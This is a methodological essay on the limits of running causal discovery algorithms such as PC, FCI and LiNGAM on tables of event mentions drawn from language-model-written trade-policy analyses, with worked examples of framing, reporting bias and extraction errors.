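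The method infers the direction from the shape of the noise. If x causes y in this way, fitting a line that predicts y from x leaves errors that are independent of x. Predicting x from y instead leaves errors that are uncorrelated with y but depend on it; for example, they may be more spread out at some values of y than at others. With Gaussian variables this difference disappears. Kameyama and colleagues ran two versions of the method. The original uses independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to recover the noise terms. The other, introduced in *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011), finds the causal order through repeated regressions.

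Columns of zeros and ones cannot satisfy these assumptions. In the worked example, the best linear prediction of Y from T is 0.2 + 0.6T. When a document mentions tariffs, the error is either 0.2 or −0.8, and when it doesn't, the error is either 0.8 or −0.2. You can tell from the error whether the document mentions tariffs, so the noise is not independent of the cause.

In the worked example, swapping the labels T and F leaves every count unchanged, so no method can find a reason in the table to prefer T → Y → F to its reverse. LiNGAM would still put the events in some order, but with real samples that order would depend on chance differences between the counts, or on details such as the order of the columns. Glymour and colleagues say more generally that direction is difficult to recover from discrete data, especially when variables have few possible values, unless the analyst already knows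 the form of the causal process, which nobody does for mentions of tariffs and the yen.

Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can never fully confirm the model's assumptions. But they observe that the component analysis tends to give stable results from different random starting points when the model holds, and unstable ones when it doesn't. Repeating the LiNGAM runs on the trade table would therefore have been an easy test, although zeros and ones would still have been unsuitable data even if the results were stable.

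### Allowing for hidden causes

FCI drops the assumption that the table includes every common cause. It begins much as PC does, runs further tests, and produces a graph with three kinds of mark at the ends of its lines. An arrowhead at Y on the line between T and Y means Y does not cause T. A tail at T means T causes Y, possibly through other events. A circle means the independences are compatible with either an arrowhead or a tail. A line with arrowheads at both ends means neither event causes the other and a hidden common cause connects them.

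For the original chain, FCI would leave a circle at both ends of every edge. For the collider, it would produce T o→ Y ←o F, where "o" is a circle. PC's version of the collider implies that mentioning tariffs makes a model more likely to mention the yen. FCI's version implies only that mentioning the yen doesn't lead the model to mention tariffs or investment. That remains true even if the connections come entirely from the choice of angle, as in the example with hidden factors.

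FCI can still establish a definite arrow in some cases. In the earlier example with four events, tariffs and investment both affect the yen, and the yen affects import costs. If a hidden factor influenced both the yen and import costs, tariffs and import costs would be dependent given the yen. The tests show that they are independent given the yen, so FCI can rule out the hidden factor and draw a full arrow from the yen to import costs. An official could take such an arrow more seriously than any that PC draws, though it still depends on faithfulness and on the tests being right.

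Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, extended these guarantees to samples that exclude some cases for reasons related to the variables. This would matter if somebody discarded documents that were too short or hard to process. Because FCI is cautious, it needs more tests, often with more events held fixed. Colombo and colleagues designed a faster variant that conditions on fewer variables, partly because tests with many conditions have little power in small samples.

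### What a hundred documents can support

The Japanese study has 30 events, which make 435 pairs. If none of the events were related, about 43 pairs would still pass the first test at the 0.1 level. In the gold study, which has 20 events, about 19 of the 190 pairs would pass. Later rounds of PC delete only some of these false lines, because a chance correlation between two columns usually persists when PC holds an unrelated third event fixed.

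With 100 documents, a stricter significance level would let fewer chance correlations through, but it would also make PC miss more real ones. Vo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *ACCESS*, built a similar table from everyday stories, counting how often each kind of event occurs in each story. They ran PC at a level of 0.01, with chi-squared and G-squared tests, which suit counts. At that level, only about four of 435 unrelated pairs would pass the first test. But in the weak chain from tariffs to investment, PC would miss the correlation between the two ends about 19 times in 20, instead of three times in four. That increases the risk of false colliders, unless PC also removes the other lines.

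Conditioning makes the shortage of documents worse. A test of two events given a third divides the 100 documents among eight cells, an average of 12.5 per cell. Conditioning on two events gives 16 cells with about six documents each, and conditioning on three gives 32 cells with about three each. Documents don't spread evenly, so some cells have fewer than the average. In the original example, two of the eight cells have an expected count of 2. If three unrelated events each appear in 20% of documents, fewer than one document in 100 will mention all three.

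PC treats a failure to find dependence as independence and deletes the line. So it tends to keep too many lines after the first round and then, as the cells empty, to delete some it should have kept. Each deletion also changes which events PC conditions on next and which trios could be colliders, so one error can affect arrows elsewhere in the graph.

Even the order of the columns can change PC's output. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 samples, using 25 random orders of the genes. Each run produced roughly 5,000 lines. About 1,500 lines appeared for every order, but about 2,000 appeared for half of the orders or fewer. They found the effect minor when there are few variables, so a table of 30 events should be much less sensitive. Still, the events are ordered by arbitrary cluster numbers, which should not affect any conclusion about trade policy. Their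 modified version of PC keeps the same lines whatever the column order, and further changes make the arrowheads independent of the order too.

Whoever runs this method can get more rows by running the model again, unlike an economist with 40 years of data. With 1,000 documents, PC at the 0.1 level would detect the correlation between the ends of the weak chain about nine times in ten. A level of 0.001 would also become practical, with less than one false pair expected in the first round, although detecting a correlation as small as the one in the weak chain at that level would take still more documents. There seems to be little reason for a study to stop at 100 documents when the only added expense is computing. But more documents would reduce only the errors due to chance, and would also make PC detect weaker dependencies that result from how the model frames its analyses.

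### Checks against chance

The most direct check is to repeat the test on a fresh set of documents, using the same event categories. Of 435 unrelated pairs, about four would pass at the 0.1 level in both sets, and only about two of those would have correlations in the same direction.

Bootstrapping needs no new documents. A program draws 100 rows from the table at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some documents appear several times and others not at all. It runs PC on the new table, repeats both steps perhaps 1,000 times, and records how often each line appears in the resulting graphs. Glymour and colleagues recommend distrusting a graph that varies widely between runs, but warn that a stable one may still be wrong.

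Resampling preserves any chance correlations in the table. Among 435 unrelated pairs, about five will have a correlation above 0.25 or below −0.25 in a table of 100 documents. Such a pair would pass the first test in about 80% of the resampled tables. That edge frequency would only measure how closely the resampled tables resemble the original, not whether the pair is related.

Resampling can still help researchers choose what to test by experiment. Glymour and colleagues describe a study of which genes affect when a small plant, *Arabidopsis*, flowers. The researchers had 47 samples and over 21,000 genes. They ran PC on 100 random halves of the data and ranked the genes by how consistently they appeared to affect flowering time. The top 25 included five genes already known to affect it. The researchers could grow and test mutants for nine of the others, and four of those nine genes also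 affected flowering time. That is a good result from so few samples, but the researchers needed the experiments to tell those four genes from the other five.

Shuffling the columns could test whether the gold graph's readability means anything, and it also gives a baseline for the graph's size. Running PC on 1,000 shuffled tables shows how many lines and arrowheads to expect by chance. If the real table gave 40 lines and the shuffled ones usually gave between 20 and 30, the real table would contain some structure, but a large share of its lines could still be false. In *Are you doing better than random guessing?*, Petersen (2024) calls for negative controls of this general kind for evaluating causal discovery algorithms.

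Faltenbacher and colleagues add a check that takes almost no extra computation. Their coherency score, in its simplest form, is the share of PC's test results that agree with the graph it finally draws. On a standard dataset about cars, PC ran without any visible conflict but scored 0.917, so some of its tests contradicted its graph. A score below 1 means that at least one test was wrong or that the data don't fit the kind of graph PC looks for. A graph can score 1 and still be wrong. For example, the collider that PC draws in place of the chain can score 1, because PC never tests the two ends again with the middle event held fixed. Versions of PC that run this extra test could detect the error.

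### Three algorithms, one table

Some researchers treat agreement between algorithms as a further check. *Advanced analysis of formulation parameters governing encapsulation efficiency*, a study of drug delivery, compares PC, GES and LiNGAM to make the results less sensitive to any one algorithm's assumptions and to small samples. Comparing algorithms offers some protection against the first problem but not the second, because all three use the same rows.

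PC and GES are also too similar for their agreement to mean much. In large samples they converge on the same equivalence class under nearly the same assumptions. For a pair of events in 100 documents, the BIC penalty is equivalent to a significance test at about the 0.03 level. If no events were related, about 14 of the 435 pairs would pass both that test and PC's first test at 0.1. Agreement on those pairs would not be independent confirmation, because GES would only have applied a stricter threshold to the same chance correlations. The algorithms also share errors from earlier steps. For example, a missed merge gives every algorithm the same misleading negative correlation.

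Kameyama and colleagues report that GES and LiNGAM tended to preserve the same broad groups of events as PC in the Japanese study. One group concerns investment and local sourcing, and another links technology restrictions to procurement rules and supply shocks. The algorithms differed mainly on the direction of arrows among closely related policies and among events about the yen. *Causal relations of health indices inferred statistically using the DirectLiNGAM algorithm* reports a similar result in medical data, where PC and GES gave much the same pattern of connections as DirectLiNGAM but differed from it on some relations.

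We would expect this if the correlations in the table were strong enough to show which events go together but contained little information about direction. In that case, the groups are probably a real feature of those 100 documents. If LiNGAM agreed with PC or GES on an arrow, that would add little evidence, because LiNGAM has no sound basis for directing arrows between columns of zeros and ones.

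### What word order could add

Outside information about order can direct lines that the table cannot. If an official knows that the tariffs came before the fall in the yen, the line between T and Y must point from T to Y. The other line must then point from Y to F, because otherwise Y would be a collider. *Retrieving Classes of Causal Orders with Inconsistent Knowledge Bases* (Baldo, Ferreira and Assaad, 2026) describes the general rules for working out such consequences. Knowing only that the investment came after the fall in the yen would direct Y → F but leave the line between T and Y undirected.

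Events in a forecast do not always have dates, so word order is a tempting substitute. A model writes from left to right, so later passages cannot affect earlier ones. If tariffs nearly always come up before the yen, an arrow from the yen to tariffs is a poor account of how the documents were written.

Word order can direct the arrows in the mention graph, but those directions can be wrong about the model's assumptions. Analysts often mention an outcome before its cause, so many of the arrows could point from effect to cause.

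Using the order of mentions also raises practical difficulties. Only 40 of the 100 documents in the original example mention both tariffs and the yen, so the other 60 contain no information about their order. If 25 of the 40 mention tariffs first and 15 mention the yen first, neither direction describes them all, but a causal graph can include only one. An opening summary that names every event would also fix the order of first mentions before the analysis began. Cutting a document off after its first mention of tariffs and having the model continue would test influence better, but that is an experiment rather than causal discovery from a table.

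Words such as "because" and "leads to" are more informative about the model's assumptions than position is, since they state a direction, but they may not separate direct causes from indirect ones. In an example from Baldo and colleagues, people say that a sedentary lifestyle causes type 2 diabetes, even though the effect runs entirely through obesity. Someone who collected these statements from all 100 documents could count how often the model writes that tariffs weaken the yen and how often it writes the opposite, without running PC.

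## How a model's writing choices create dependencies between events

Kameyama and colleagues treat each document as a "scenario sample", as though the model had simulated one possible future and described what happens in it. Weather forecasters produce samples like this by running a simulation many times from slightly different starting points. In each run, it either rains in Osaka on Tuesday or doesn't. If the documents were like these runs, the table would contain 100 simulated futures, and causal discovery would reveal something about how the model's simulated economy works.

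A zero in the table means only that the text doesn't mention the event, whereas a zero in a weather simulation means that no rain fell. The model may have left the event out because it seemed minor, off the subject or too obvious to mention. A one is hard to interpret too. An analysis might describe a base case in which Japan negotiates an exemption and a worse case in which broad tariffs hit its exports. That document gets a one for both events, although the text never puts them in the same future. So two columns may vary together because of how the model chooses which events to mention, and not only because of what it assumes about the economy.

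### A shared frame

Suppose half of a model's documents present American policy as a trade war and half as a series of business deals. A trade-war document mentions tariffs and "Buy American" rules with probability 0.8 each. In the other documents, both probabilities are 0.2. Within each group the two mentions are independent, and the model assumes no causal link between tariffs and the rules.

Of the 50 trade-war documents, we expect 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 to mention both. Of the other 50, we expect 50 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table:

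| | Buy American rules mentioned | Buy American rules not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs mentioned | 34 | 16 |
| Tariffs not mentioned | 16 | 34 |

The chi-squared statistic measures how far these counts are from independence:

χ² = 100 × (34 × 34 − 16 × 16)² / (50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 12.96

Two unrelated events would give a value this large about three times in 10,000, so PC would keep the line between them. The counts are the same as those for tariffs and investment in the earlier chain, where the yen connected the two. PC could remove that line by holding the yen fixed, but it can't remove this one because it would have to hold the frame fixed, and the table has no column for the frame.

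Other events can only partly stand in for the frame. Suppose mentions of export controls follow the same pattern, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Then 80% of the documents that mention export controls are trade-war documents, so the group still mixes frames. Holding export controls fixed lowers the correlation between tariffs and Buy American rules from 0.36 to 0.26, and PC would usually still keep the line between them. With five or six such events, PC can hold more of them fixed at once, which lowers the correlation to about 0.17 or 0.15. A correlation that small is often undetectable in 100 documents, so PC would drop many of the lines. With enough documents, it would connect every pair. FCI would also connect every pair, with a circle at both ends of each line, so its output wouldn't distinguish a shared frame from one event causing another.

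Sometimes a column captures the frame. Event 10 in the Japanese study is an escalation of trade tensions between the United States and China. If the trade-war documents all mention it and the others never do, PC can hold it fixed and remove the line between tariffs and Buy American rules, leaving only lines connecting tensions to each policy. This pattern may only reflect how half the documents begin, even though it looks like an economic claim that tensions drive both policies.

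Language models are prone to such splits because every word they write affects the ones that follow. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took answers from GPT-3.5, swapped in other likely tokens one position at a time, and sampled new continuations. On one question, most continuations sampled before a particular token gave the correct name, while nearly all those sampled after it gave the same wrong name. Some of these forks occurred at content words and others at function words such as "that" or "who". GPT-3.5 is an old model, but *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), which samples 20 continuations at each position, also concludes that a single token can completely change a text's meaning.

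Once a model has started writing in one direction, it tends to continue in that direction. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens in Llama models and found that it usually falls as a text gets longer. Training a model to follow instructions also reduces this number sharply, in some cases from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. But even 1.2 options per token would give 1.2²⁰, or about 38, effectively different openings over the first 20 tokens, which is enough for a few competing frames.

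### Length, topic and the request for causes

Like frames, document length has a hidden influence on mentions, because longer documents mention more of everything. Suppose half the documents are long and mention each event with probability 0.6, while the short ones do so with probability 0.3. Every pair of events then has a correlation of about 0.09, which is too weak to notice in any one pair. But across the 435 pairs in the Japanese study, about 100 would appear dependent in PC's first test at the 0.1 level, compared with 43 if the events were unrelated.

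The topic has the opposite effect on some pairs. An analysis of how American policy affects Japan has to include at least one way that policy affects the Japanese economy. In a broader collection of analyses, tariffs and export controls might each appear half the time, independently. If only analyses that mention at least one of the two count as answers to the prompt, a third of the answers mention both, a third mention only tariffs and a third mention only export controls. Among these answers, the correlation between mentioning tariffs and mentioning export controls is −0.5. Relevance to the topic plays the same role here as the scholarship in the earlier example.

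The instruction to keep in mind "what causes what" can also mislead PC, because a model may mention only one cause of an event when one is enough to explain it. Suppose a model assumes that tariffs and interest rates both weaken the yen. Half its documents mention a weak yen and give one of the two causes, chosen at random. The other half mention none of the three. Tariffs and interest rates then never appear in the same document, and their mentions have a correlation of −0.33. PC would connect them, even though the model assumes that they act separately and at the same time.

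### What goes without saying

Writers also leave out what readers can work out for themselves. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the resulting mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "hugged" only 610,000 times. People also rarely state a consequence that is certain, so they are unlikely to write "I paid for the book and then I owned it".

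Gordon and Van Durme describe another effect, which matters more for a table of mentions. When one fact implies another, stating the first makes people less likely to state the second. Someone who writes that a woman is a Canadian citizen is less likely to add that she was born in Canada, but would probably mention her birthplace if it were Egypt.

A strong causal assumption can produce a negative correlation, because a model may leave out an effect that the cause already implies. Suppose a model assumes that tariffs raise import prices and writes 100 documents. Of the 50 that mention tariffs, only 10 also mention higher prices. Of the other 50, 25 mention higher prices, because nothing else in the text implies them. The PC algorithm would connect the two events, but its graph doesn't show whether a dependence is positive or negative, so a reader could mistake the line for evidence that the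 model tends to mention them together. If the model mentioned higher prices equally often in both groups, PC would draw no line.

Training on such text could also distort a model's assumptions, but the evidence is mixed. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes that likely events are underrepresented in text and unlikely ones overrepresented. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that earlier models partly corrected for this but tended to overestimate very rare events. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that much larger models overcame some of the bias when asked for the typical colours of objects. Models trained on images and captions have had more trouble with the bias, and *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) presents evidence that more data and larger models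 alone don't solve it.

A current language model may well have learned much that its training texts rarely state. This makes its omissions harder to interpret, because a model that has learned that tariffs raise prices can still leave this out, like an analyst who sees no need to say it. Unmentioned factors can also affect a model's decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports attributes that changed the decisions of six models without appearing in their stated reasoning. Where it reports no such effect, the usual reason is that the model cited the attribute, so omission is common but far from universal.

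The method also misses links that the model includes in every document. If all 100 documents say that tariffs will weaken the yen, the program drops both columns, so the link can't appear in the graph.

In the Japanese study the program probably removed nothing, since it formed at most 30 groups and 30 events remained. But nearly constant columns cause much the same problem. Suppose 98 of 100 documents mention tariffs and 50 mention a weak yen. The positive relation is strongest if neither of the two documents without tariffs mentions a weak yen. Even then, chi-squared is 2.04, which is too low to be significant at the 0.1 level. Kameyama and colleagues don't report how many documents mention each event, so readers can't tell which links are missing for this reason.

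Splitting a subject into several events can also hide how common it is across documents. Tariffs appear in at least six of the 30 labels in the Japanese study. Every document could discuss tariffs without any of those columns being constant, because the columns would vary with which aspect of tariffs each document discussed.

### Frequency and belief

How many documents mention an event depends partly on the temperature setting, so the columns can't be read as probabilities. If 60 of 100 documents mention a weak yen, the model doesn't necessarily give it a 60% chance. Suppose one early token decides whether a document discusses the yen, and the model gives the token that leads to the yen a probability of 0.8. At a temperature of 1, about 80 of 100 documents will discuss the yen. At 0.5, about 94 will. The model, and whatever it assumes about exchange rates, is the same in both cases.

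The wording of a prompt also affects how often models repeat the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors, the most effective rewordings of the prompt cut the most common idea from 48% to about 34% of the answers they could classify. Models don't seem able to match their output to a probability even when asked to. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every test when asked to produce independent draws from a stated distribution.

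Treating frequencies as beliefs is easier to justify for questions with competing answers. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the share of continuations that reach each answer as the model's degree of belief in it. That is reasonable when the model has to choose one answer, but the events in an analysis are rarely alternatives to each other. A document can mention tariffs and leave out gas imports without implying that a claim about gas imports is false.

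*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that models can name many more valid examples than they usually write about. The experiments asked ten models for things like a short story about a well-known chemist. On average, ten answers from a model contained between 1.9 and 4 different valid names, and raising the temperature didn't add many more. But when the prompts kept asking for someone new and ruled out earlier answers, the models produced far more names, in one case about 100 times as many. Similarly, a model that keeps writing about tariffs may be able to name many other ways for American policy to affect Japan.

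### What a hundred similar documents are worth

Recent models still repeat themselves a good deal. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests of 15 newer models, answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had found. They also counted ideas with a measure called the effective number:

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use idea i. If four ideas are equally common, the result is 4, and it falls towards 1 as more of the answers use the same idea. For the plain request it was about 3.3, even after pooling answers from all 15 models.

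*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) is closer to policy analysis than the work on metaphors, because its first steps are almost those of causality elicitation. The researchers had 27 models write about 155 topics, then split the texts into claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. The variety of claims has risen substantially over three years, but every model still produced less variety than the top 40 pages of a web search. Larger models produced less variety than smaller ones. A researcher could therefore get more varied documents from a smaller model, but would learn little from them about the model the trade ministry uses.

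Using a version of the same model with different training may not help much either. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the repetition to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for metaphors about time, the model never used the sandwich and compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. Five to seven copies of the sandwich example were enough for the model to learn it. Further training can therefore introduce new ideas, but less easily than it strengthens old ones.

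Similar documents are still independent draws, so for estimating how often the model mentions something, 100 documents count as 100. Repetition reduces what they reveal about links. If 95 documents mention tariffs, any comparison rests on the five that don't. For measuring how much a mention of tariffs changes the chance of mentioning investment, the sample is worth roughly

4 × n × p × (1 − p) = 4 × 100 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 19

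documents split evenly between the two groups, where n is the number of documents and p is the share that mention tariffs. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on diversity, cites a related finding: each further essay by a model adds less new material than the last, and the decline is faster than for essays by people.

The sample is smaller still for conclusions about how the model writes on a subject in general, because all 100 documents answer one prompt. Suppose the wording of the prompt accounts for 10% of the variance in whether a document mentions an event. For estimating how often the model mentions it across all reasonable wordings, 100 documents from one prompt are then worth

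1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9

documents from separate prompts. Even a million documents from the same prompt would be worth no more than 10. Wright and colleagues used 200 prompt templates for every topic, and Kameyama and colleagues could do something similar. The wording would then become another common cause of mentions, but a harmless one, since a researcher knows which prompt produced each document and can adjust for it.

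### Adjusting for what came earlier

Weber, Rudinger and Van Durme (2020) faced a similar problem with fiction in *Causal Inference of Script Knowledge*. They wanted to learn which events lead to which in everyday situations, and objected to methods based on how often events occur together. In their example, stories about eating popcorn might often include crying because both go with a sad film, but adding popcorn to a story would not make a reader expect tears. They note that an event in their model is "solely a property of the text", as is a mention in the document-event matrix.

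Their solution treats what came earlier as a confounder, meaning a common cause that distorts the relation between two events. Let eᵢ₋₁ and eᵢ be successive events in a story, M the events before them, and T the passage that describes eᵢ₋₁. They calculate

P(eᵢ | do(eᵢ₋₁ = k)) = the average of P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₁ = k, M, T) over M and T

The average covers all histories and passages in the collection, not just those that occur with event k. In the framing example, suppose half of all stories include a sad film, and popcorn and crying each have a probability of 0.8 with the film and 0.2 without it. Crying then occurs in 68% of stories with popcorn and 32% of stories without. After adjustment, the probability of crying is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 with or without popcorn, so popcorn has no effect.

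Weber and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate these probabilities from 7,101 novels. Because stories leave events out, annotators also judged which unstated events had probably happened in 2,000 examples. Raters then scored, from 0 to 100, how likely one event was to follow or result from another. Pairs chosen by the causal method averaged 49.7, compared with 36.0 for the next best method. When the task was to continue a chain of three events, the causal method scored 60.1 against 57.4, and the difference was not statistically significant. The results support adjusting for earlier events when looking for pairs, although the method was tested against readers' intuition rather than a known causal structure.

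The approach assumes that events appear in the order they happen, but analyses often don't follow that order. It also assumes that the earlier events capture everything in the earlier text that affects which event comes next. A frame can easily violate this assumption. The sentence "Washington now treats trade as a weapon" may not match any event in the table, but it could make both tariffs and Buy American rules more likely to come up later. For practical reasons, Weber and colleagues also limited the history to the ten preceding events, which could leave out the opening of a long analysis.

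Language models suit this kind of adjustment better than novelists do in one respect. Nobody can record everything that influenced a novelist, but a language model's next token depends only on the prompt, the text so far and a random draw. The text before a mention of tariffs therefore contains whatever frame the model has adopted, unless the model reasoned beforehand in text that the researcher can't see. However, no two documents are likely to share the same opening pages, so the researcher has no matching documents to compare. Summarising the earlier text as a list of events would produce matches, but it would also bring back the assumption that frames violate.

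A researcher could make a rougher adjustment with the existing documents by labeling each document's frame from its opening paragraph and running the tests separately for each frame. In the trade-war example, the false link would disappear. The adjustment would work only for frames the researcher thought to look for. Adopting the practice of annotating unstated events would be riskier, because the annotators' causal assumptions would enter a table meant to reveal the model's.

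### Frames as assumptions

The best defense of the method is that the trade official may need to see the model's framing. In the Japanese graph, arrows run from tighter USMCA rules of origin and from export controls to stricter Buy American rules. Kameyama and colleagues call this a "bundled representation in the narrative space", because the documents repeatedly discuss the three policies as part of the same American pressure. If the ministry uses the model for briefings, its staff will keep reading about these policies together and may start to expect one whenever they see another.

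A frame may also reflect a causal assumption. A model might write about tariffs and Buy American rules together because it assumes that a shift toward protectionism in Washington leads to both. That shift would then be a common cause in the model's assumed graph, and it would explain the dependency between the two policies.

This is a good reason to take the links seriously, but it doesn't justify the arrows. The model could assume a protectionist turn without expecting tariffs to bring about Buy American rules, and an official who read the arrows as causal might wrongly conclude that the model expects a deal on tariffs to ease the procurement rules. The same counts could also come from an editorial choice, such as writing about company strategy instead of the wider economy. To see which policies the model bundles together, it would be simpler to group the documents by the events they mention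 and describe each group, without arrows that could be mistaken for causal claims.

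## Tests on text whose causal structure is known

Kameyama and colleagues had no correct graphs to compare theirs with. Other researchers have tried parts of the same procedure on texts whose causal structure is known, either because people annotated the causes or because the researchers chose them before anyone wrote the text. The closest of these tests is ACCESS, a benchmark that Vo and colleagues built from 9,513 human-written short stories about everyday life.

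### Everyday stories with an answer key

A program grouped similar descriptions of events, and ten annotators corrected the groups, leaving 725 events, such as a person needing money or getting a job. Three annotators then judged which events cause which, counting one event as a cause of another only if the effect follows directly and would not usually happen without it. They settled on 1,494 causal pairs by majority vote. The resulting answer key therefore reflects what people find plausible about everyday life. A researcher can score both the grouping step and the causal graph against it.

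To test grouping, Vo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the descriptions in more general terms. They then ran four clustering algorithms and compared the results with the annotators' groups. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The best algorithm scored 0.168, and the other three scored below 0.02. On average, more than 40% of a group's members belonged in another group. The main problem was that the model generalised too far. It rewrote both "Amanda feels excited" and "He is scared" as a person feeling an emotion. It rewrote "Tom works hard" as a person doing something, which would fit almost any sentence.

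GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But even when people did the generalising, the best algorithm scored only 0.347, so better rewriting alone would not solve the problem.

The answer key is also strict. The annotators distinguished "it rains" from "it may rain", and going to the gym from deciding to go. A trade official would want the same strictness, because nearly everything in a forecast is something that "may" happen.

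Clustering can also put a cause and its effect in the same group, since the two often share most of their words. Two widely used algorithms scored 0.25 and 0.36 on a measure of how often this happens, while the one that Vo and colleagues designed scored 0.001. But their algorithm could use existing annotations of which events cause which, and a researcher trying to discover a model's assumptions has no such annotations.

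For the graph, they made a document-event matrix from the corrected groups, treating each story as a document. They ran PC and three newer machine-learning methods on five sets of frequent events, ranging from 5 to 45 events. All four methods had a low F1, a score that is high only if most of the arrows a method draws are right and it finds most of the true ones. The methods tended to draw many arrows, most of them wrong, but with 45 events most methods drew none. Two other algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM, found no arrows in any set.

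Vo and colleagues suspect that these results occurred because a table of co-occurrences doesn't contain enough causal information. Bad grouping can't explain the results, because people had corrected the groups. The age of the language model can't explain them either, because this part of the test doesn't use one.

Part of the explanation may be that the table is nearly empty. Including 45 events in ACCESS meant accepting some that appear in only about 25 of the 9,513 stories. Two unrelated events that rare would appear together in 0.07 stories on average, so a single story that happens to mention both is enough to pass a chi-squared test at the 0.01 level. A hundred analyses of one trade question would have far more events in common, so PC may do better on them than it did on ACCESS.

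### The result in PC's favour

To build the key, Vo and colleagues had annotators judge candidate pairs. They took 2,862 pairs from an existing dataset in which people had marked causes in individual stories, and added pairs that PC had linked across the whole collection. The results were much more encouraging than the project's previous finding: the annotators judged 61.5% of PC's pairs to be causal, compared with 39.6% of those from the dataset.

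The 725 events form 262,450 possible pairs, and the key contains 0.6% of them. Nobody judged the pairs that neither source proposed, so the true share is probably higher, but PC still did far better than picking pairs at random.

This is compatible with the poor graphs, because the annotators' test was easier to pass. Annotators could choose either direction, so a pair passed even if PC's arrow pointed the wrong way. Causal pairs that PC missed also did not count against it. Suppose PC links 20 pairs among events that have 40 true links, and annotators accept 12 of the 20, a success rate of 60%. If half of those 12 arrows point the wrong way, only 6 of PC's 20 arrows are right, and it has found only 6 of the 40 true links, which gives an F1 of 0.2. The two tests also used different tables, since PC proposed the annotators' pairs from counts of mentions instead of zeros and ones.

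The comparison with the existing dataset makes PC look a little better than it is. The dataset includes a pair of events if one led to the other in even a single story, and many such links don't hold in general. PC needs a pattern across stories, which filters out one-off connections.

These results support using PC's lines as a shortlist of event pairs for the trade official to examine. They don't support relying on the arrowheads, and they give little support for treating a missing line as a sign that two events are unrelated.

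### How recording errors create false links

The ACCESS stories had corrected groups, but the trade analyses did not. Even if everything else is ideal, errors in the table can make PC draw a line that shouldn't be there.

The earlier chain runs from tariffs (T) to a weak yen (Y) to investment (F), with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at each link. PC removes the line between T and F because they are independent given Y. Suppose extraction randomly misses 20% of the mentions of a weak yen and records the other two events perfectly. Of 100 documents, 50 mention a weak yen, and the program finds it in 40.

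In those 40, tariffs and investment are still independent. The other 60 are a mixture of 50 documents that really don't mention a weak yen and 10 in which the program missed it. In the 10, tariffs and investment are both common, and in the 50, both are rare. The expected counts in the mixture are:

| Weak yen recorded as absent | Investment mentioned | Investment not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs mentioned | 8.4 | 9.6 |
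| Tariffs not mentioned | 9.6 | 32.4 |

Tariffs appear in 18 of the 60 documents and so does investment. If the two were independent, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the documents would mention both, but the actual share is 8.4/60 = 0.14. The test statistic for these counts is

χ² = 60 × (8.4 × 32.4 − 9.6 × 9.6)² / (18 × 42 × 18 × 42) = 3.4

The 40 documents with a recorded weak yen add nothing to the test statistic, so the total is 3.4 on 2 degrees of freedom. If the events were independent, a value at least that large would occur about 18% of the time. Real samples vary around the expected counts, and a test at the 0.1 level, as in the Japanese study, would keep the false line in about half of those samples.

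Sampling more documents makes this error more likely, even though it protects a study against chance correlations. With 200 documents the statistic doubles to 6.8, which independent events would reach only about 3% of the time, and PC would keep the line in three samples out of four. With 1,000 documents the statistic is 34, and even a test at the 0.001 level would nearly always keep the line.

PC would then connect all three events with lines that have no arrowheads. A reader would probably conclude that the model links tariffs to investment by a route that doesn't go through the yen. FCI would also connect all three, but with a circle at both ends of every line, which at least isn't misleading.

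Grouping errors have the same effect. Suppose extraction is perfect, but the yen's group also includes descriptions of an unrelated event that 30% of documents mention. About 38% of the group's members are then misplaced, close to the average in ACCESS. This time, the documents recorded in the table as mentioning a weak yen are a mixture of some that do and some that mention only the unrelated event. With 100 documents, the statistic is 5.3, and PC would keep the false line about two-thirds of the time.

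### How often extraction goes wrong

*Mining Natural Language Internet Data for Causality* reports some of the newest figures on extraction, for a small model trained for the task and tested on three collections of text in which people had marked causes and effects. The model found 74% to 79% of the marked text, and 65% to 68% of what it selected was correct. These figures count characters, so some of the shortfall comes from disagreement about where a description begins and ends, which people also disagree about. A miss rate of 20% is still plausible for a model of this kind.

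A large current model would probably miss fewer events. If extraction misses 5% of the mentions of a weak yen, the statistic is only 0.45 at 100 documents but 4.5 at 1,000, so the false line becomes a problem only in large studies. Anyone running the method should estimate the miss rate by comparing a few dozen analyses with the table before deciding how many more to generate.

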